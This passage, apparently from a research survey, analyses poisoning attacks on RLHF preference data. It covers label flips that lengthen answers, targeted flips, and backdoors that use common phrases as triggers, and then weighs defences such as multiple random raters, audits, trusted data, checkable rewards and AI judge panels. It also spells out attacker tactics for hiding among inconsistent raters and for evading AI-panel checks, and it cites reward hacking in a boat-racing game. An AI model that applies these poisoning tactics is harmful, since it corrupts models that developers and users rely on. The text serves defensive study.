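Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested how much seeing the whole dataset helps an attacker. Their attacker wanted a model to write longer answers, which cost more where customers pay by length, without making it noticeably less safe. They flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset about harmful answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF. One version of the attack, RankPoison, chose the flips by comparing pairs across the dataset and checking them against a clean reward model. The other chose randomly from pairs whose rejected answer was longer.

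| Labels flipped | Average answer length in tokens | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, chosen | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The random version fairly represents what ordinary malicious raters could do, since anyone looking at a pair can see which answer is longer. It was already fairly effective, increasing length by 10 tokens. Choosing which pairs to flip raised the increase to 22 tokens and did less damage to safety, so a developer who tests for harmful answers would be less likely to notice the better-informed attack.

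Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor without editing any prompts. As the trigger, they used questions already in the data that began with "How". The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 70.2% of these questions, compared with 54.4% of other prompts. So raters who can't insert a trigger may still use a common phrase as one, although honest labels on other prompts with that phrase will dilute the attack.

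An attacker's knowledge helps most when the goal is narrow. Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model rank a single chosen answer above or below others. With about 30,000 pairs from a safety dataset, they reached a 100% success rate by flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90. The dataset contained many near-identical prompts and answers, so the attacker could find plenty of pairs that resembled the target.

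The effect carried through to the language model. Before the attack, the model chose the target answer less than 1% of the time. After RLHF, it chose that answer 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were. These results come from a single run. Other applications were harder to attack. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, attacks that flipped 10% of the labels succeeded only a little over half the time.

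The 0.3% figure is the share of labels an attacker would need to corrupt, not the share of raters. The 90 labels have to be particular ones, so a rater who handles a random 1% of the data would see about one of them. To control half of them, the attacker would need about half the workforce, or access to the labels after the raters had finished. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting the attacker to a subset of the data. The attack's success fell relatively slowly as the subset shrank, but they tested this only on robot control and video games, so we don't know whether it holds for language models.

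An attacker who sees everything can reduce the number of flips further. Kusaka and colleagues take the flips that another attack has chosen and look for a smaller set with the same effect on the reward model. They started from a RankPoison attack on 5% of the labels. Their method removed none of the flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, 8% to 13% on one of 73,907 pairs, depending on the model, and 20% to 30% on one of 160,800 pairs. Larger datasets contain more redundancy, so there are more ways to produce the same result. However, part of the reduction came from a weaker attack. For one model on the largest dataset, the increase in answer length dropped from 55% to 27%.

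Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, when the features are fixed, a richer set of features never reduces the number of labels an attacker must flip to reach a given target. This is compatible with the lower bounds, where more features mean a higher minimum error. In the lower bounds, the attacker picks the most damaging target, and more features give more targets to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues hold the target fixed, so more features only leave the attacker fewer substitutes for the labels it would otherwise have to flip.

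Some targets are out of reach even for an attacker who knows everything. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives conditions under which no choice of $K$ flips can succeed against DPO with fixed features. Each flip pushes the trained policy in a direction that depends on the pair. If no push is larger than one unit, the combined push from $K$ flips is at most

$$\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

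where $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is the greatest overlap between the directions of any two pushes. When $\mu$ is 1, a hundred flips may push with a force of up to 100. When $\mu$ is 0.2 the limit is about 46, and when the directions have nothing in common it is 10. If the target needs a stronger push than this, the attack is impossible.

The required push grows with the number of honest labels that contradict the target. An attack on general behaviour therefore needs roughly ten times as many flips when there is ten times as much similar honest data, so its success depends on the attacker's share of the data. The formula gives a weaker guarantee for real datasets than it appears to, because a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons is enough to bring $\mu$ close to 1.

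The same paper reports small tests on Reddit preferences. In one, the attack took about a seventh of a millisecond to find which seven of 50 labels to flip. The test was built so that seven flips would be enough, so it shows how quickly a fully informed attacker can find a solution when there is one, but not how often there is one.

The experiments suggest that choosing which labels to flip modestly increases an attacker's effect when the goal is a broad change in behaviour. It about doubled the effect in Wang and colleagues' test and almost quadrupled it in the Reddit experiment with 48,000 flips. Choosing can help far more when the target is a single answer or a rare topic, but the attacker must know which labels matter and have access to them.

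### How ordinary inconsistency hides attackers

Researchers staged all the attacks on preference data described here, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* states that its 30% attack is not an estimate of how common attacks are. None of these attacks is a confirmed case of malicious raters poisoning a major developer's data, but that is only weakly reassuring, because honest raters contradict themselves so often that sabotage could easily go unnoticed.

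Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how consistently people rated very similar material in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. When the same person rated such material twice, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

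In the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies don't cancel out. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues study the quality of honest feedback, but their finding also matters for security. An attacker who wants a model to tolerate harmful requests would push the labels in the same direction as inconsistent honest raters do, so an unusually lenient set of labels could come from either. The developer also couldn't screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

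Disagreement among honest raters can hide a saboteur. As a rough calculation, suppose honest raters disagree with the majority 27% of the time. Over 1,000 labels, that is about 270 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 14. A saboteur who reports the opposite of their real verdict on 50 of the 1,000 pairs would disagree about 293 times. Roughly one honest rater in 20 would disagree at least that often by chance, so in a workforce of 1,000 the saboteur would be hidden among about 50 honest raters.

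The saboteur is much easier to spot if all 50 pairs concern one topic and the developer looks at that topic separately. An honest rater would disagree with other raters on about 14 of the 50 pairs, and the saboteur on about 36. Making this comparison requires several raters per pair and a record of who gave each label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the RLHF datasets available for analysis don't reliably include rater identities, so anyone who trains on public data may be unable to make the comparison.

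Wu and colleagues argue that subjectivity also protects attackers because a developer can attribute a drop of a few points in a reward model's accuracy to disagreement among raters. In their safety experiment, they tried three automatic defences: removing statistical outliers, removing the labels that the model fitted worst, and adding randomness to training. None had a significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

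Filtering out inconsistent raters may help an attacker. A saboteur who always favours the harmful answer on a topic is consistent and would pass the filter. If two of 100 raters are saboteurs and the developer drops the 30 least consistent, both saboteurs remain, and their share of the raters rises from 2% to 2.9%.

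## What extra information can lower or remove the error floor

An error floor exists because two different worlds produce the same labels. If the trainer can observe something else that differs between those worlds, the floor falls or disappears. People who find the theorems too pessimistic often have this kind of extra information in mind, such as a record of who gave each label or the results of a test that a program can run. Whether they are right depends on how hard that information is to get and whether an attacker can corrupt it too.

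### Several raters on every pair

Suppose a developer picks five raters at random from a large pool to judge every pair. One rater in ten is malicious, and the honest raters always agree. The attackers win a pair only if they hold at least three of the five seats, which has probability

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

They therefore win about 0.9% of pairs, compared with 10% if one rater judged each pair. The developer pays for five times as many labels.

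This works because random assignment stops the attackers from concentrating their votes. Suppose a million pairs get five labels each, and the attackers supply 500,000 of the five million labels. If they can choose their pairs, they can cast exactly three votes on each pair they target and win 167,000 pairs, or 17%.

| Malicious share of raters | Pairs lost with five random raters | Pairs lost with nine random raters | Pairs lost with five raters if attackers choose |
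|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | almost none | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 17% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 30% | 16% | 9.9% | 50% |

The difference is largest for small groups of attackers. Attackers with 0.1% of the labels could take over about 1,700 pairs of their choice, which may cover an entire rare topic. Under random assignment, they would probably not take over any of the million pairs.

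Random assignment also weakens backdoors. Many of the attacks described earlier rely on the same person writing the trigger into the prompt and supplying the false label. If the developer sends users' prompts to its own randomly chosen raters, the malicious share of labels on triggered prompts falls from 100% to roughly the malicious share of the rater pool. The developer has to pay for new labels on every prompt that comes from outside, including those in public preference datasets.

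Honest raters often disagree, which makes majorities less reliable. If honest raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of five is wrong on 12.6% of pairs with no malicious raters and on 22.4% when a tenth of the raters always vote for the worse answer. More raters per pair would reduce both figures, but the closest comparisons would remain unsettled, as in the two-worlds calculation.

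A record of who gave each label helps further. In the example where honest raters always agree, an honest rater sides with the majority on 99.6% of pairs, compared with about 5% for a rater who always lies. The developer can soon identify the liars, drop their votes and recount the pairs they won. An attacker who lies on only one topic is harder to spot, especially in a small specialist pool. If the same five doctors judge every medical pair, three who collude outvote the other two every time.

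### Choosing between candidates with trusted data

Majority voting fails when most raters are malicious, but the labels may still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest and nothing about the rest. When half the data is false, no method can always tell which half is real, but a learner can still return both answers. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate.

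The list can be short because false data that resemble the honest data can't shift the answer very far, and false data that look very different form their own cluster. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is honest, only about $1/\alpha$ separate clusters as large as the honest one can fit in the dataset. For example, there are about four candidates when a quarter of the data is honest.

A small amount of trusted data can then pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and they expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only logarithmically with the length of the list. Suppose two candidate reward models predict opposite winners on certain pairs, and honest raters favour the true winner 70% of the time. The developer collects 58 trusted labels on such pairs and keeps the candidate that agrees with more of them. This picks the wrong candidate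 at most 1% of the time, however large the untrusted dataset is. The trusted labels should come from pairs where the candidates disagree. If they disagree on only 1% of pairs, a developer who picks pairs at random needs about 5,800 labels to get 58 useful ones.

On a single pair, the list contains only "A is better" and "B is better", so only the trusted labels help decide between them. The untrusted data help when raters' opinions are correlated across many questions. With 1,000 disputed questions, settling each one separately would take 58,000 trusted labels. If the raters fall into four consistent blocs, the developer only has to find the honest bloc, which takes three comparisons between candidates, or 174 trusted labels.

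The chosen candidate may still be inaccurate. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data. Collecting more data does not reduce this error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that if the list contains only rough estimates, the final answer will also be rough. It describes the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data as an open question.

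Trusted data help little against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because trusted labels on prompts without the trigger are the same whether or not there is a backdoor.

### Auditing raters after they have finished

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this idea to crowdwork. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and the manager scores a few personally. A share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, meaning they make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would. The others may collude and may know everything about how the reliable raters behave. The aim is to select a share $\beta$ of the items whose average quality is at most $t$ below that of the true best share $\beta$.

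Their method looks for groups of raters with similar opinions. Any two raters will probably have no items in common, so it has to infer the groups from the overall pattern of scores. It then compares the groups with the manager's scores. Up to constants and logarithms, the work required is

$$\text{manager: } \frac{1}{\beta t^2} \qquad\qquad \text{each rater: } \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3t^4}$$

and neither figure grows with the number of items if the number of raters grows in step. Suppose a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and $t$ is 0.1. With the logarithm included, the manager has to score about 900 items, which is affordable and close to the minimum for any method. But each rater has to score about 2.5 million, which is impossible. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' figure is probably higher than necessary. With 90% reliable raters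 and $t$ at 0.2, it drops to about 1,700 items per rater and 120 for the manager.

The manager's scores are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Without them, the attackers could copy the reliable raters' ratings but shuffle which items they apply to, and the two groups would look equally consistent.

When the manager checks raters also matters. Managers often check raters by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know. Colluding raters who recognise these questions can answer them honestly and lie on the rest. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the manager scores items only after the raters have submitted their ratings, so the attackers can't adapt. A developer can do the same by choosing which pairs to audit after all the labels are in.

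Audits make the developer depend heavily on the auditors. A few hundred trusted labels may decide which bloc of raters the developer follows, so a malicious auditor can do far more harm than a malicious rater. Like trimming, auditing can also discard honest minority views.

### Collecting more evidence where it is thin

In the earlier two-answer example, an attacker who controlled 1% of a million records could rewrite all 10,000 records on a rare answer and cause a loss of 1/2. Suppose the developer buys 20,000 new ratings for $20,000, half for each answer, and the attackers again control 1%. They can change 200 ratings, which can shift one answer's average by 0.02. So, apart from sampling noise, a wrong choice based on the new ratings loses at most 0.02.

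Collecting new ratings on a rare topic helps only if attackers supply a small share of them. Attackers who can choose their tasks can pick that topic and fill the new batch with false ratings. Like trusted data, new ratings are little use against a trigger the developer doesn't know.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a companion to their work on fixed datasets, proves that fresh data can help even when the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ is unknown. The attacker sees everything the learner does and can corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes. No method can guarantee an error below order $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data. But natural policy gradient, a standard method, achieves an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the corrupted rewards are bounded. With unbounded rewards, a version that filters out suspicious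 data achieves order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Neither method requires $\varepsilon$ as an input.

The learner needs a good exploration policy, a way of trying options that covers whatever the best policy would do. In the work on fixed datasets, Zhang and colleagues put the error at order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the square root of the relative condition number, which here compares the best policy with the exploration policy. With 1% contamination and a condition number of 2, the error is about 0.14, ignoring constants. With a condition number of 100, it is 1, so there is no guarantee.

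The result is consistent with He and colleagues' theorem that methods with low regret on clean data are easy to attack. An exploration policy keeps trying options that look poor, so its regret on clean data can be high. The developer gains robustness but has to accept poor answers during training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on simulated robot control, where it was strongly robust. Language-model training uses similar algorithms, including PPO, but the developer has to send some of the new answers to raters to get the benefit, because scoring them only with an existing reward model adds no new human evidence.

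### Cross-checking sources

Everitt and colleagues describe a case where additional sources of reward information remove the error floor completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt state's inflated reward against observations from other states. They consider learners that can also observe a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a supervisor to evaluate it from a safe place.

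Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives corrupt observations. If the learner can observe both rewards from each state, and from both it observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. If the learner can observe each state's reward only from that state, observing 0 and 1 leaves three of the four possible pairs open.

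More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the learner can find every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. The average loss then shrinks to zero as learning continues. In preference training, the role of these states might be played by different sources of feedback, such as employees, contractors, users and automated tests. Five sources would be enough to tolerate two corrupt ones.

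Everitt and colleagues consider faulty sensors, and their proof requires all the uncorrupted sources to agree exactly. Human judgments are noisier, so a developer would have to average many labels from each source before comparing sources. The sources must also actually be separate. Two contractors who recruit from the same crowdwork site may employ the same saboteurs, and if every source is corrupt in a consistent way, comparing them won't reveal the corruption.

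A learner with only one source of feedback can still limit its loss by choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. If good options are plentiful and at most 0.1% of all options are corrupt, choosing among those with an observed reward above about 0.97 keeps the average loss to about 0.06. An attacker who plants a few perfect-looking answers gains little, because the learner rarely picks them.

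### Knowing where the labels are unreliable

A calibration oracle is a hypothetical tool that flags the prompts on which feedback is unreliable. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, compares learning with and without one. A share $h$ of prompts is hard, and on those prompts the votes lean only slightly one way, by an amount $s$ from an even split. If choosing the wrong world costs $\gamma$, every method that uses $n$ labels has a worst-case loss of at least

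$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp\big(-4nhs\,\mathrm{artanh}(2s)\big).$$

Gaikwad's bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so it describes how many samples are needed rather than a permanent floor, although Gaikwad calls it an impossibility result. If 1% of prompts are hard and the votes split 60 to 40, the bound is 11% of $\gamma$ after 1,000 labels and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

With the oracle, the developer needs to label only the flagged prompts. In the same example, cutting the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes about 230 labeled prompts, which the developer finds by screening 23,000. If the oracle misses half of the hard prompts, the developer has to screen twice as many.

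This calculation requires the votes to lean in opposite directions in the two worlds. If an attacker makes the votes lean the same way and equally strongly in both, the exponent becomes zero and the bound never falls below $\gamma/4$. Gaikwad's description of the bias seems to produce this result. The two worlds have opposite best answers, but in one of them the labels favour the worse answer, so the same answer wins most votes in both. Taking a majority on the flagged prompts then doesn't help, because the oracle shows where the labels are unreliable but not which answer is right.

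An oracle could still show the developer where to use trusted labels. Gaikwad suggests doing the flagging with a classifier trained on a small set of audited prompts. Attackers could evade the classifier by choosing a topic that the audited prompts don't cover.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks the developer needs no raters. A program can run the tests on a piece of code or check each step of a formal proof, and malicious raters can't affect the result. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a rule scores them. Training then favours the answers that scored better than the others. This method uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. The one exception they mention is training spread across many people's computers, where an untrusted machine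 can supply poisoned answers.

The developer now has to trust whoever writes the tests, because an attacker who can alter a test controls its result. Rules can also fail without an attacker. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the learner scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Checked rewards also don't necessarily remove earlier damage. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor survived a final training stage that used them.

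For some questions, a program can check part of the answer. It can compare the dose in a medical answer with a reference table, leaving raters to judge only how clearly the answer explains it. Malicious raters then cannot affect the check on the dose, which is the most dangerous part to get wrong. The floor remains for judgments that no simple rule can make, such as whether an answer is cruel or an essay is good.

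### AI raters

AI raters are cheap, and nobody can bribe them. If their mistakes were independent, a panel of them would be a powerful check on human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, $\phi$ was 0.39 and the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

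On a test of preference judgments, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% if their errors had been independent. On the main task, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

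Human panels were about twice as independent by the same measure. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. It also treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't detect a group of people who vote together.

Using better models as raters may not remove shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and these persisted with each vendor's more expensive models. A panel of AI raters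 is therefore close to the shared-bias case in Shi and colleagues' proof.

Agreement with people on average can hide such errors. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge's scores for business decisions correlated better with human scores than the human scores did with one another. But the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and these exaggerated differences raised the correlation.

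AI raters can still reduce the work of an audit. Suppose 10,000 of a million labels are false, the rest are correct, and a panel of AI raters is right on 92.7% of pairs. The panel will disagree with about 9,300 of the false labels and 72,000 of the correct ones. If trusted raters recheck only those pairs, they will find about 93% of the false labels while checking about 8% of the pairs.

An attacker who can run the same models can defeat this check. The panel mislabels about 73,000 of the million pairs, seven times as many as the attacker needs. If the attacker puts all 10,000 false labels on those pairs, the panel's labels will match every one. A hired rater who is assigned pairs at random can't arrange this, but a user who writes the prompts can test them on the models first.
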